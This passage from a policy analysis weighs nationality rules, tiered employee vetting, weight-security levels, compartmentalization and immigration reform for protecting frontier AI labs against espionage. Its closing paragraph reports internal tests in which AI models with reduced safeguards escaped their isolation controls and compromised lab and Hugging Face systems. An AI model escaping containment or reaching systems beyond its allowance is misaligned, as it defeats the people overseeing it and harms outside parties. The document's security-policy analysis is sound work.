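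Qian's case shows that a researcher's skills can be more useful to a rival than the secrets he knows. By 1955 his classified information was old, but he could still train engineers, organize a large program and judge which designs would work. A frontier researcher barred from current models would keep the same kind of ability long after the details of any one model had lost their value.

It is harder to say what would have happened if the government had left him alone. He might have gone back to China anyway. China also received extensive Soviet help with its early missiles, so it would probably have built them without him, though perhaps more slowly. Donovan's claim that the decision created today's strategic situation is stronger than the history supports.

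Qian's treatment was also much harsher than an access rule. Officials accused him personally, locked him up and sought to deport him, and he had few other places to use his skills because nearly all advanced rocket work was military. An AI researcher who lost access to one model could choose from many other jobs. Qian is famous because his return turned out so badly for the United States, while the many Chinese-born scientists who stayed do not get that attention, so his case is no guide to how often exclusion backfires.

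### Departing researchers and spies

Supporters of restrictions can reply that a researcher who leaves openly takes less than a spy does. Nobody can memorize a file of model weights, and a researcher who leaves stops learning the lab's secrets that day, while a spy can keep copying them for years. The lab can also change its plans when it knows someone has left, but it may never discover a spy.

This argument is strong for weights and weaker for training methods, some of which are short enough to remember. Unlike a stolen document, a former employee can also explain why a method failed three times before it worked, and can help invent the next one. Kraus argues that China is already so close behind that copying American methods can give it only limited help. If so, theft and departures both matter less, and most of the harm from excluding researchers comes from losing their future work.

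The comparison depends on how many people the rule drives to China and how much each one takes with them. At the hypothetical lab described earlier, excluding 100 PRC nationals, each with a 1 in 500 chance of stealing something important, prevents 0.20 expected thefts. If the exclusion causes ten of them to join Chinese competitors when they would otherwise have stayed, China gains more than it loses when the average departure is worth more than 2 percent of an important theft (0.20 ÷ 10).

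| Extra departures to Chinese competitors | Break-even value if 1 in 5,000 would steal | Break-even value if 1 in 500 would steal | Break-even value if 1 in 100 would steal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 100 | 1% of a theft | 10% of a theft | 50% of a theft |
| 10 of 100 | 0.2% | 2% | 10% |
| 30 of 100 | About 0.07% | About 0.7% | About 3% |

An engineer who understands a lab's whole training process could plausibly be worth more than 2 percent of a major theft, while someone who maintained a single internal tool might be worth almost nothing. The table also omits the work the American lab loses, which counts against exclusion even if every excluded researcher stays in California.

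Many excluded researchers would have good reasons to stay in the United States. ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) reports that the largest pay packages for AI specialists in China reached about 20 million yuan ($2.8 million) a year in 2026, while Kraus reports that American companies have offered a few stars more than $100 million. Researchers who want to run very large experiments would also have fewer options in China than the country's size suggests, because only about a dozen Chinese companies can still afford to spend heavily on training large models from scratch, and US export controls limit their access to the best chips.

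But an access rule would weaken some of these attractions. A lab's computing power is of little use to researchers who are barred from the models it trains, and the lab might not keep paying them top salaries for lesser work. Family can be a reason to leave or to stay. One researcher who had studied at MIT joined the Chinese lab Zhipu because his wife lived in China, 凤凰网 reports. Someone with a spouse and children in San Francisco might accept a duller job to stay there.

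Metz and Tan report that Sheehan thinks the benefits of employing Chinese researchers far outweigh the risk of espionage. His study counts researchers who stayed but has no data on theft, so it supports his view of the benefits better than his view of the risk. It suggests that mass departures are unlikely if most researchers keep meaningful work. If a rule covered the whole industry and left PRC nationals with no comparable job in the United States, past behavior would be a much weaker guide to whether they would stay.

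## Vetting individuals according to the access they need

A lab could avoid many of these departures by judging employees individually instead of excluding whole nationalities. Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel proposed a detailed version of this approach in a July 2026 Just Security article, with closer checks on people whose access would let them do more harm. Nationality would still matter where export law requires it, but a person's contacts and conduct would decide most cases.

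### Technology control plans

Khawam and Schnabel start from the technology control plan, an employer's written procedures for access to controlled technology. Defense contractors, chipmakers and universities have used such plans for decades. BIS looks for six elements: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation.

At a lab, a senior executive might approve and fund the plan. Badge readers would keep most staff out of the rooms where weapons tests run, and only named accounts could open the results. The security team would vet the account holders before giving them access. Testers would learn what to do if a model produced what looked like controlled information, and an auditor would regularly review whether each account holder still needed access.

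Information security would have to change the most. An aerospace company can log who opened which drawing, but an internal AI model can generate controlled information that was never in any file. Khawam and Schnabel therefore want labs to log what employees type into internal models and what the models output. The log could deter misuse, help the lab detect violations, and provide evidence if the lab decides to report one to the government.

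However, a log records a release only after it has happened. The log of a successful weapons test would also contain the dangerous answers, so a spy might want to steal it, and reviewers would need permission to see those answers. Logging raises privacy concerns too, because people ask AI models about their health and their disputes with managers as well as their work. A lab could reduce these concerns by letting only a few reviewers read the logs, and only for security reasons.

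### Three levels of scrutiny

Under the proposal, most employees would need only an immigration status check and a screening against the government's lists of restricted people and organizations. Staff who query unreleased models or run tests involving weapons or cyberattacks would also have their "substantive contacts" with certain countries reviewed. The few people who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would face the closest scrutiny, including a detailed questionnaire and continuous vetting.

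The government already grades its own jobs in a similar way. Under the eCFR's *Sensitivity level designations and investigative requirements*, agencies sort national security positions into three levels by how much damage the person in the job could do.

#### Substantive contacts

The test for the middle group comes from section 126.18 of ITAR, the exemption for approved foreign companies that employ people from other countries. The State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2011) introduced the policy, which requires companies to screen these employees, explicitly approve their access, and keep records.

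The current text of the eCFR's *Exemptions regarding intra-company, intra-organization, and intra-governmental transfers to employees* lists the contacts with a restricted country that matter in screening. They include regular travel to the country, a home or salary there, business relationships, continued allegiance, and recent or continuing contact with its agents, brokers or nationals. Companies must keep the screening records for five years and show them to the State Department on request.

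Under the rule, nationality does not "in and of itself" prohibit access, but if an employee has substantive contacts with people from China or another country under the policy of denial, the company must presume a risk of diversion unless the State Department decides otherwise. Read literally, the rule could cover a researcher who phones her parents in Chengdu, and even an American who shares an office with a PRC national. A lab that adopted this test would have to narrow it, perhaps to contacts with officials, military-linked institutions and competitors.

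#### The government's clearance guidelines

For the most sensitive roles, Khawam and Schnabel would adapt SEAD-4, the guidelines officials use for security clearances. The Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017) cover 13 subjects, including foreign influence, finances, drug use and the handling of protected information. Officials must consider both favorable and unfavorable information about the "whole person". For past misconduct, they consider how serious and recent it was, how old the person was at the time, and whether it is likely to happen again.

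An official who has a concern about an applicant can still recommend approval, with a warning or with measures that manage a specific risk. The guidelines also forbid discrimination by national origin, but in practice applicants with family in China will face harder questions than applicants with family in Ireland.

#### The SL5 standard

Security Level 5 (SL5) is RAND's term for protection that could plausibly stop the most capable governments' top-priority operations. In March 2026, the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with security staff from the labs, published a draft standard for reaching that level. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) gives every job one of five sensitivity levels, from ordinary corporate access to custody of the weights.

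All employees would complete a "Private SF-86", a disclosure form modeled on the government's clearance questionnaire. At the top two levels, the lab would also interview the employee and their references. It would repeat the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Staff at the third level would have to report foreign contacts and accept limits on outside jobs. Those at the fourth would also have to give notice of travel, and those at the fifth would also face restrictions after they leave the company.

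This is much more demanding for ordinary staff than Khawam and Schnabel's version, under which most people would not fill in such a form. The extra demands may be hard to justify for someone who designs advertisements. Thiergart and colleagues also leave open how to screen people who are not US citizens to an equivalent standard, which is a serious gap for labs with large foreign staffs. An American investigator cannot easily interview someone's old neighbors in Chengdu, and trying could draw official attention to the person's family.

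### Three employees

Priya, an Indian citizen on an H-1B, builds the billing page for a lab's public chatbot and has no access to unreleased models. Human resources staff confirm her identity and immigration status, and nobody asks about her family. The export compliance team checks her name and any other current employer against the government's lists. If the software reports a match, a compliance officer compares details such as dates of birth, since many people share a name. Priya keeps working in the meantime because nothing she handles is controlled. If the match is real, the company's lawyers work out what the listing forbids.

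Lin, the hypothetical researcher from Chengdu, is 35 and has a green card. She applies to join the team that tests whether new models can help people build biological weapons. Export law treats her as a US person, so the lab does not need an export license. A security team that does not report to her manager asks her the same questions it asks every tester, about travel, property, income and contacts in restricted countries. She mentions her parents and her old classmate at a Chinese AI company.

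The team asks whether the classmate has shown interest in her work and whether any official has approached her parents. If neither has happened, it could approve her on condition that she reports any later approach. If the classmate has been asking for test results, the lab might refuse her this role but let her keep her current one.

If an official has threatened a researcher's parents, the lab should restrict her access while it gets help from the FBI, but it should not punish her for telling the truth. Otherwise the next person in her position will stay silent. Tom Lyons, a former CIA officer who cofounded the 2430 Group to counter economic espionage, proposed similar legal protection in his *Written Testimony Before the Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). Under his proposal, Chinese researchers could report pressure and receive protection rather than prosecution.

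Mark, a US citizen born in Ohio, runs the storage system that holds the weights. He could do more damage than Priya or Lin, so he completes a detailed questionnaire, and an investigator interviews him and his former managers. The lab's insider-risk team reviews his finances, foreign ties and past conduct. A government agency might help if it has an agreement with the lab.

Two years later, the team learns that Mark has $90,000 in new debts, which nobody would have looked for under a nationality rule. That day, it suspends his ability to move weights but leaves his pay and other duties alone. It then asks SEAD-4's questions about people who already have access, including whether he reported the problem himself, answered truthfully and sought help. If the debt came from medical bills and he has a repayment plan, the lab might restore his access with a warning. If he hid a gambling problem and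 lied about it, he would probably lose the role.

### California's background-check law

Most frontier labs have their headquarters in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA) regulates many background checks. If an employer uses a third party's investigative report, it must tell the person in writing what the inquiry covers, get written permission, and let the person request a copy.

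A candidate's right to a copy of the report causes the most trouble for counterintelligence. Lyons told the Senate Judiciary Committee in April 2026 that the law effectively prevents companies from checking for foreign influence, because a candidate should not see a counterintelligence assessment. If a report listed an applicant's meeting with a particular Chinese intelligence officer, a copy would warn an applicant who really was an agent, and it might reveal the source of the information.

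But the requirements Lyons describes do not stop a lab from asking about travel, income or relatives, and an honest employee who sees the answers in a report learns nothing dangerous. A copy of the report also lets employees correct mistakes, such as an investigator confusing an employee's cousin with an army officer of the same name. The conflict is most serious when a report contains secret intelligence, which private investigators seldom have.

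Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether continuous monitoring is feasible in California and Illinois, which both have strict privacy laws.

Khawam and Schnabel suggest two remedies. First, the government would run the sensitive part of the check, keeping the intelligence and sending the lab only a recommendation about access. Second, Congress would override the procedural requirements of ICRAA and similar state laws for defined sensitive AI roles, while leaving the protections in place for everyone else.

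Lyons would go further by giving technology companies federal authority to check employees for "foreign ownership, control, or influence", a test the government normally applies to companies. He also proposes mandatory counterintelligence assessments and foreign influence checks for every federal contractor and grant recipient, including many universities and businesses with no connection to frontier AI.

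Either remedy would make errors harder to correct. If an agency advised against giving Lin access, her lab would not know whether the agency had a record of her meeting a spy or had mistaken her for someone else. Federal rules give people refused a clearance some opportunity for review. A lab employee would need something similar, such as an independent reviewer who could see the whole file. Overriding state law has the added drawback that the employer would hold both the secret report and the power to act on it. Government checks therefore seem better suited to cases that involve intelligence, provided the employee can appeal.

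### What the government and the labs are doing

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave agencies including the National Security Agency (NSA) 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing" companies. These partnerships "may include" help with vetting, shared threat intelligence, joint security exercises and better protection for data centers.

This wording does not require any company to accept vetting or any agency to offer it. The memorandum does not explain whom the agencies would check, whether foreign nationals would qualify, or what an employee could do about a mistake. It also cannot override California law, because that would take an act of Congress or a conflict with existing federal law.

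In the RAND report *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) had already listed wider access to government vetting programs among the ways the government could help labs without regulating them. They expected such voluntary cooperation to place little burden on companies but to improve security only in certain areas, and only at participating labs.

The deadline passed in early October. On December 8, the NSA announced that it was working with AI labs and that foreign intelligence services were "actively targeting" the labs (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). It is unclear whether this work includes vetting. No agency or lab appears to have published the terms of a vetting program or the number of employees checked.

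The labs have expanded their own security teams. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and that Anthropic has recruited from the US intelligence community for "internal risk" roles, which involve watching its own staff. OpenAI's head of corporate security, Aristedes Mahairas, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. Former officials know how foreign services recruit people, but at a private company they lack the legal powers and intelligence files they had in government.

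Anthropic told the newspaper that it has strict personnel vetting, access controls and monitoring for insider risk. It did not publish its vetting criteria, so outsiders cannot tell whether it varies its checks by role, as Khawam and Schnabel recommend, or treats foreign nationals differently. Some labs also restrict access to their buildings. Meta keeps staff from other teams out of its Superintelligence Lab's building, and even senior vice presidents need approval to visit.

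Anthropic warns in its stock market filing that people have tried to get jobs there under false identities and that it expects more attempts. A nationality rule is weak against this tactic because an agent with convincing fake American papers would pass. Everyone a lab hires, including people in low-risk roles, needs a basic identity check.

*OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that researchers called for tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information after the arrest of the OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recorder. The case also exposes a weakness in vetting by role. The engineer's official access did not include the room he allegedly bugged, so a lab that based its checks only on that access could have underestimated the harm he could do.

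### How often vetting would be wrong

No lab has published error rates for its vetting, but an invented example can show how they matter. Suppose 200 people work in a lab's sensitive roles, and each has a 1 in 500 chance of stealing something important over five years. The expected number of thieves is 0.4. If vetting flags 80 percent of thieves and 5 percent of innocent people, it will flag 0.32 thieves and about 10 innocent people on average, so about 97 percent of the people it flags will be innocent.

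| Thieves flagged | Innocent people flagged | Expected thieves found | Expected false alarms | False alarms per thief found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 0.32 | 10 | 31 |
| 40% | 5% | 0.16 | 10 | 62 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.32 | 40 | 125 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.08 | 40 | 499 |

In the last row, vetting is no better than choosing people at random. Excluding everyone in a group with the same 1 in 500 risk would also affect 499 innocent people for each thief. Even mediocre vetting would therefore disrupt far fewer people per theft prevented than a blanket exclusion. However, the exclusion would stop every theft that depended on that group's access, while vetting would miss some.

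The harm from a false alarm depends on what the lab does next. An extra interview means an uncomfortable hour for an innocent employee, but losing a role can damage a career. If a lab resolved every doubt against the employee, as SEAD-4 requires for clearances, many false alarms would lead to exclusion. The lab is also tempted to err in the other direction and overlook warning signs in a star researcher whom a rival would hire.

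False alarms would probably fall unevenly across ethnic groups, even if everyone answered the same questions. Suppose 50 of the 200 people have close relatives in China. If vetting wrongly flags 15 percent of them but only 2 percent of the others, it will produce about 7.5 false alarms in the first group and 3 in the second. The first group, a quarter of the staff, would get 71 percent of the false alarms.

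The lab could reduce this imbalance by looking for evidence of pressure or concealed payments instead of counting relatives. It could also compare error rates across groups and have someone outside the security team review refusals. These steps would help the lab defend against a discrimination claim, but some imbalance would remain because Chinese intelligence services do pressure people through their families.

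Vetting also misses people whose circumstances change. A review should find contacts like Linwei Ding's secret work for Chinese companies, but a check when Google hired him could not have, because he had not yet started that work. Repeat screening and a duty to report outside jobs would have had a better chance, though he could have lied. Many of the American spies in Herbig's study held security clearances, so they had passed investigations that a private lab would struggle to match.

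### PRC nationals and weapons data

Vetting cannot replace an export license. A careful review might support an application under the EAR, but a PRC national without a green card would still have to wait for the government's decision before starting the controlled work.

Under ITAR, even a perfect review would not help, because the US has a policy of denying export licenses for China. If Lin had applied for the testing job at 32, while on an H-1B, she could not lawfully have seen any ITAR technical data the tests produced.

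This is why Khawam and Schnabel accept keeping some PRC nationals out of weapons tests. At the hypothetical lab, 91 of the 1,000 researchers are PRC nationals on temporary visas. If 30 researchers run weapons tests and the same share of them are PRC nationals on temporary visas, the exclusion would affect about three people.

A smaller risk would remain for the other 88. One of them might ask an internal model an ordinary engineering question and receive controlled missile data in reply. Limits on which models each employee can use would make this less likely, and the logs would help the lab find and report it, but the release would still be unlawful.

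The State Department has proposed a change that would help some former Chinese citizens. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Regulations to Be Amended*, releasing technical data to someone would count as an export only to countries where that person currently holds citizenship or permanent residency. Lin's cousin Chen, who gave up his Chinese citizenship when he became Canadian, would count only as Canadian. His employer might still need a license, but the policy of denial for China would no longer apply to him. The proposal would not help a current PRC national on a temporary visa.

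## Limiting access for everyone and widening who is eligible

Even careful vetting will clear some people who later steal secrets and turn away others who never would. Two further groups of proposals depend less on judging individuals. The first would limit what any employee can take from a lab, regardless of nationality. The second would change which foreign researchers are eligible for restricted work.

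### Protecting weights from the whole staff

RAND's 2024 study describes five levels of security for model weights. The measures from the third level up are meant to stop employees as well as outsiders. At those levels, a lab keeps the weights on a few central, monitored systems and authorizes fewer people to access them. More than one person must approve sensitive actions. Staff work with the weights through software that makes the file hard to copy.

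A researcher who studies a model's mistakes could use an approved program to send it thousands of test questions, and even to order further training, without having the model file on her laptop. An engineer repairing the storage system might need direct access to the file, but a colleague would have to approve the session and the system would record it.

At the fourth level, hardware also limits how fast data can leave. If a model's weights fill two terabytes, a thief needs 20 days to copy them at 100 gigabytes a day, or about five and a half years at 1 gigabyte a day. Some of RAND's experts thought this measure extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought it ineffective and very disruptive. A tight limit is probably easier to impose on a research system than on one that serves millions of customers.

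The experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number falls to perhaps the "low tens", while others considered such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. RAND expects copy-resistant software to ease the conflict by letting most people do their jobs without direct access.

Limiting access for everyone could greatly reduce theft. In the hypothetical lab with 100 PRC nationals among 1,000 staff, suppose 300 people can access the raw weights. Barring the PRC nationals among them would remove about 53 percent of the expected thefts. Cutting the group to 30 people, with the same mix of nationalities, would remove 90 percent. However, a foreign intelligence service might then concentrate on those 30. If each became three times as likely to steal, the reduction would be 70 percent, and if each became ten times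 as likely, there would be no reduction.

Requiring a second person's approval helps only if that person pays attention. Suppose a lab assigns approvers at random and 1 employee in 500 would knowingly help a thief. If the other approvers check every request properly, only 0.2 percent of the thief's requests get through. If they approve one request in ten without reading it, about 10 percent get through.

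RAND's higher security levels are expensive and slow to reach. In early 2025 the Institute for Progress (IFP) wrote that no AI training data center had reached the fourth level and urged the Defense Department to build a pilot. RAND said in 2024 that the fifth level was not yet achievable and would probably require help from the national security agencies.

### Methods that researchers carry in their heads

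Controls on model weights do little to protect training methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable a method is and how easy it is to defend. The transformer, the network design behind modern language models, is simple enough that an overheard phone call could have leaked it. The experts they consulted also thought that even amateur spies could exploit former employees, who still remember a lab's methods after they leave.

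Their main remedy is compartmentalization, separating projects so that each person knows only part of the whole. At the second of their five levels, managers share sensitive research only with the teams that need it. At the third, each compartment has a code name, its own nondisclosure agreement and a list of authorized people, which the computer systems enforce. The fourth adds separate encryption keys for each compartment and requires two people to take part in any access to the most sensitive methods.

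A lab might put new model designs in one compartment and techniques for preparing training data in another. A thief on the data team could then steal that team's techniques but not the full recipe for a model. This separation also slows research. For example, the data team might spend months improving a technique that the designers already know will not work with the next model.

Rules that apply to everyone can still burden some people more than others. The fourth level requires employees to get approval before traveling abroad, especially to high-risk countries, and to report relationships that could expose them to coercion. These rules would hardly affect an engineer whose family lives in Ohio, but they might prevent Lin, the hypothetical researcher from Chengdu, from visiting her parents.

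At the fifth level, only people cleared by a single country have access to the most sensitive methods, which are not routinely shared with foreign-national staff. Employees might have to live on site. The strongest protection for methods therefore brings back the citizenship rule that limits on access were supposed to avoid.

A lab can protect its weights and methods at different levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that chooses the fourth level for weights and the second for methods. This would suit an international workforce but leave a serious gap, because protection against insiders begins only at the third level. The third level looks like the most practical starting point for a lab that wants to keep its foreign researchers and guard its methods against them and everyone else. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues compare its demands to what security-conscious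 defense contractors already do.

Labs can adopt most of these limits without a new law, but competition discourages them from doing so. IFP argues that a company that spends enough to stop Chinese state hackers risks falling behind its rivals. It suggests that the government speed up permits and help finance power plants for large data centers in exchange for companies accepting strict security requirements. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) also argue that Washington should treat lab security as its own responsibility instead of leaving it to business judgment.

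Mitch and colleagues compare ways to make labs comply. Standards set by Congress would cover every developer of high-risk models and provide the most security, but they would cost industry the most. Conditions on federal contracts would be easier to introduce but would reach only labs that want government business. Industry certification would cost even less, but its standards might be weak because companies could decline to join.

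### Exemptions for allied nationals

If the government imposed a nationality rule, it could exempt citizens of friendly countries. No agency appears to have drafted such an exemption for AI labs since the AI Diffusion Rule, but existing export law contains two precedents.

The first is Strategic Trade Authorization, a BIS license exception in section 740.20 of the EAR. It lets companies share many controlled technologies with more than 30 partner countries, including Britain, without individual licenses. The second is the State Department's 2024 exemption for AUKUS, the security partnership of Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Section 126.7 of ITAR allows approved organizations in the three countries to exchange much military technology without a license, but not items on an exclusion list.

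Suppose the Commerce Department puts model weights on its control list when Lin is 32, and both Lin and Emma, a British engineer at the same lab, are on H-1Bs. An exception like Strategic Trade Authorization would let Emma keep working while Lin waited for a license. The AUKUS model would need more adjustment, because it was designed for trade between approved organizations and does not clearly cover a British citizen employed directly by a California company. Under a version for AI, the government could approve the lab once, and that approval would cover all its British and Australian staff.

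Who is exempt would depend heavily on which countries are chosen. AUKUS has only three members. India is a Strategic Trade Authorization partner but was not among the places the AI Diffusion Rule favored, so an Indian researcher could be exempt under one list and restricted under the other.

An exemption for citizens of allied countries reduces the harm that a broader rule does to recruitment, but it adds no security. The agency that writes the rule can normally include the exemption without asking Congress. However, citizenship of an allied country is weak evidence that someone is safe from pressure. Lin's cousin Chen would qualify as a Canadian even though he too may have relatives in Chengdu.

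### Restrictions on named adversaries

The government could instead list the countries whose citizens it wants to exclude, as Congress did for the nuclear weapons laboratories. A similar rule for frontier labs, covering China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, would not affect Emma's access but would end Lin's unless she received a waiver. At the hypothetical lab with 260 visa holders, it would exclude the 91 from China and any from the other three countries.

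This approach is narrower than an allied exemption because researchers from Brazil, Nigeria or Switzerland would not have to wait for the US government to recognize their countries as partners. It matches the main intelligence concern more closely than the June order did. But it would not have covered the Saudi engineer accused of bugging OpenAI, or an American recruited for money.

Waivers could matter more than the list. The policy would resemble an ordinary licensing system if officials granted waivers within weeks to people who passed the kind of tiered vetting Just Security recommends, but it would be a ban on Chinese researchers if officials almost never granted them. The Commerce Department already bases many license requirements on country, so it would have a clearer legal path than a lab acting alone, which would risk a discrimination claim.

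### Faster green cards and citizenship

A green card ends a researcher's status as a foreign person, so shortening the wait for one would lift ITAR and EAR restrictions sooner without changing either set of rules. *Strengthening America's AI Workforce* (Oschinski, Feldgoise and colleagues, 2025) recommended several ways to shorten the wait.

Employers can skip much of the PERM search for American workers when a job is on a shortage list called Schedule A. The government has not updated the list since the 1990s, and it mainly covers nurses and physical therapists. Oschinski and colleagues propose adding AI occupations to the list and letting AI employers rely on their own competitive hiring process, as universities can when they recruit teachers.

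These changes would help Emma more than Lin. British applicants usually face much shorter queues than Chinese ones, so paperwork makes up more of Emma's wait. Lin would still have to wait for a green card under the limit for applicants from China, because Schedule A does not increase the number available.

Another proposal would help Lin more. Oschinski and colleagues say over 300,000 green cards authorized by Congress have gone unused, and the administration could "recapture" them for AI workers. Congress passed laws in 2000 and 2005 to recapture unused green cards, so a president who tried it without new legislation might be sued.

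They also want the Defense Department to use more of its 100 H-1B2 visas for researchers on certain cooperative military projects, since it fills only about 30 percent of them. These researchers could enter the country but would still be foreign persons under export law. The projects depend on agreements between governments, which makes the visa far more realistic for Emma than for Lin.

None of these measures would make a researcher less vulnerable to foreign pressure, so a program for "vetted researchers" would need its own security review, which Oschinski and colleagues do not propose.

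Classified work would also require citizenship, and their recommendations include no faster route to it. Under existing law, senior officials can waive the usual residence period for someone who has made an extraordinary contribution to national security, but the person must have lived in the United States for at least a year, and no more than five people can benefit each year. Congress would have to raise that limit before the waiver could help many AI researchers. Even as citizens, Lin and Emma would still need clearances.

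The table compares the proposals. "Who loses access" means access to the restricted material, not necessarily a job.

| Proposal | Security gained | Who loses access | Main cost | Legal feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer people with raw weights, copy-resistant software, two approvals | High for weights, low for methods | Anyone without a direct need, including most Americans | New systems and slower repairs | Labs can act now |
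| Separate projects, at the third or fourth level | Moderate to high for methods | Everyone outside each project | Slower collaboration; heavier personal restrictions at the fourth level | Labs can do much of this now |
| Fifth-level protection for methods | Highest | Emma, Lin and anyone else without a clearance | Severe limits on hiring, travel and daily work | Needs government help with clearances |
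| Exemption for allied nationals | None by itself | Lin, but not Emma | Disputes over which countries qualify | Agencies can write it into an export rule |
| Ban on nationals of named adversaries | Uncertain; depends on how much riskier they are | Lin, but not Emma | Loss of Chinese researchers | Possible by law or export rule; risky for a lab alone |
| Faster green cards | Little by itself | Nobody; both women gain access under export law, Emma probably sooner | Processing work and competition for a fixed total | Agencies can update Schedule A; recapture is less certain |
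| Faster citizenship | Little by itself, but makes more experts eligible for clearances | Nobody | Investigations and political opposition | Needs Congress |

### Tightening labs while admitting more researchers

Some organizations want both tighter security and more immigration. IFP's 2025 recommendations to the White House include personnel screening at advanced data centers and easier visas and green cards for AI talent. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) also called for attracting top researchers from around the world and raising security requirements for labs.

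Limiting access and widening eligibility are compatible if the security measures apply to everyone. A lab could recruit Lin and let her run experiments through copy-resistant software, while denying her and nearly all her American colleagues access to the raw weights. More immigration would then give the lab more researchers without increasing the number who could copy a model.

The aims conflict if the security measures exclude the people the immigration policy is meant to attract. Oschinski and colleagues propose a "Project Paperclip 2.0", named after the program that brought German rocket scientists to the United States after the Second World War. The Defense Department would look abroad for leading AI experts to recruit for defense work, possibly including people at Chinese labs. But the clearance and ITAR rules would bar a PRC national on a temporary visa from much of that work.

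The original program let recruits start work before they became citizens. Wernher von Braun worked on missiles for the US Army for years before he became an American in 1955. A modern version would need similar exceptions or would have to offer recruits less sensitive work at first.

Supporters could argue that offering foreign researchers less sensitive work is enough. Every researcher who leaves a Chinese lab is one fewer for China, and new arrivals could take over ordinary projects, freeing Americans for restricted ones. This might attract people who mainly want to live in the United States, but it is less likely to attract ambitious researchers who could do frontier work in Beijing. In a CSET survey cited by Oschinski and colleagues, one-third of the AI PhDs who had left the United States called immigration constraints highly relevant to their decision. Better visas would address that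 problem, but not the concerns of people who left mainly for other reasons.

Admitting more Chinese researchers could also increase espionage. At the 1 in 500 risk assumed earlier, another 100 would add 0.20 expected thefts over five years. The increase would be smaller if Chinese spying were limited mainly by the number of intelligence officers available to recruit people, rather than the number of potential recruits. Public evidence does not show which limit matters more. Restricting access would reduce the danger either way. If only three of the 100 could reach raw weights, they would add 0.006 expected thefts of weights, though methods would remain more exposed.

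Timing may be the biggest practical problem. The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's foreign staff in one evening, while Schedule A has stayed unchanged for decades. A government that promised both policies could therefore impose a nationality rule years before anyone received a faster green card. It could avoid this by exempting existing staff for a transition period, or by delaying the rule until the faster green card process was working.

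### When AI systems do more of the research

If AI systems that write code and run experiments let a team of 20 do what once took 100 people, a lab would need to give fewer people access and might find it easier to fill the remaining jobs with citizens. But those 20 might include the few experts who could tell whether the AI's results were right, so a nationality rule that removed two of them could do more damage than one that removed ten people from the original team of 100.

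Having fewer people with access would not necessarily reduce the risk either. Suppose automation halves the number of employees with access, but each can use AI tools to find and collect twice as much valuable information. If each employee's chance of stealing stays the same, the expected loss does not change. No frontier lab has published figures on which effect is larger.

AI tools can also weaken the separation between projects. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an internal coding assistant with access to a lab's whole codebase could reveal one team's methods to someone on another. If Lin's project did not include the new model design, the lab would have to block her assistant from the design files too. Otherwise she could learn about the design by accident when asking about a software error. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' fourth level forbids outside AI coding services for sensitive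 work, so a lab would need to run its own.

AI models may also get around limits on access. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes internal cybersecurity tests in which the company's models, running with reduced safeguards, escaped the controls meant to isolate them. The models compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A lab that cut its list of authorized employees to 30 would still have to restrict every AI agent with access to the same systems, and citizenship rules would not help it do that.
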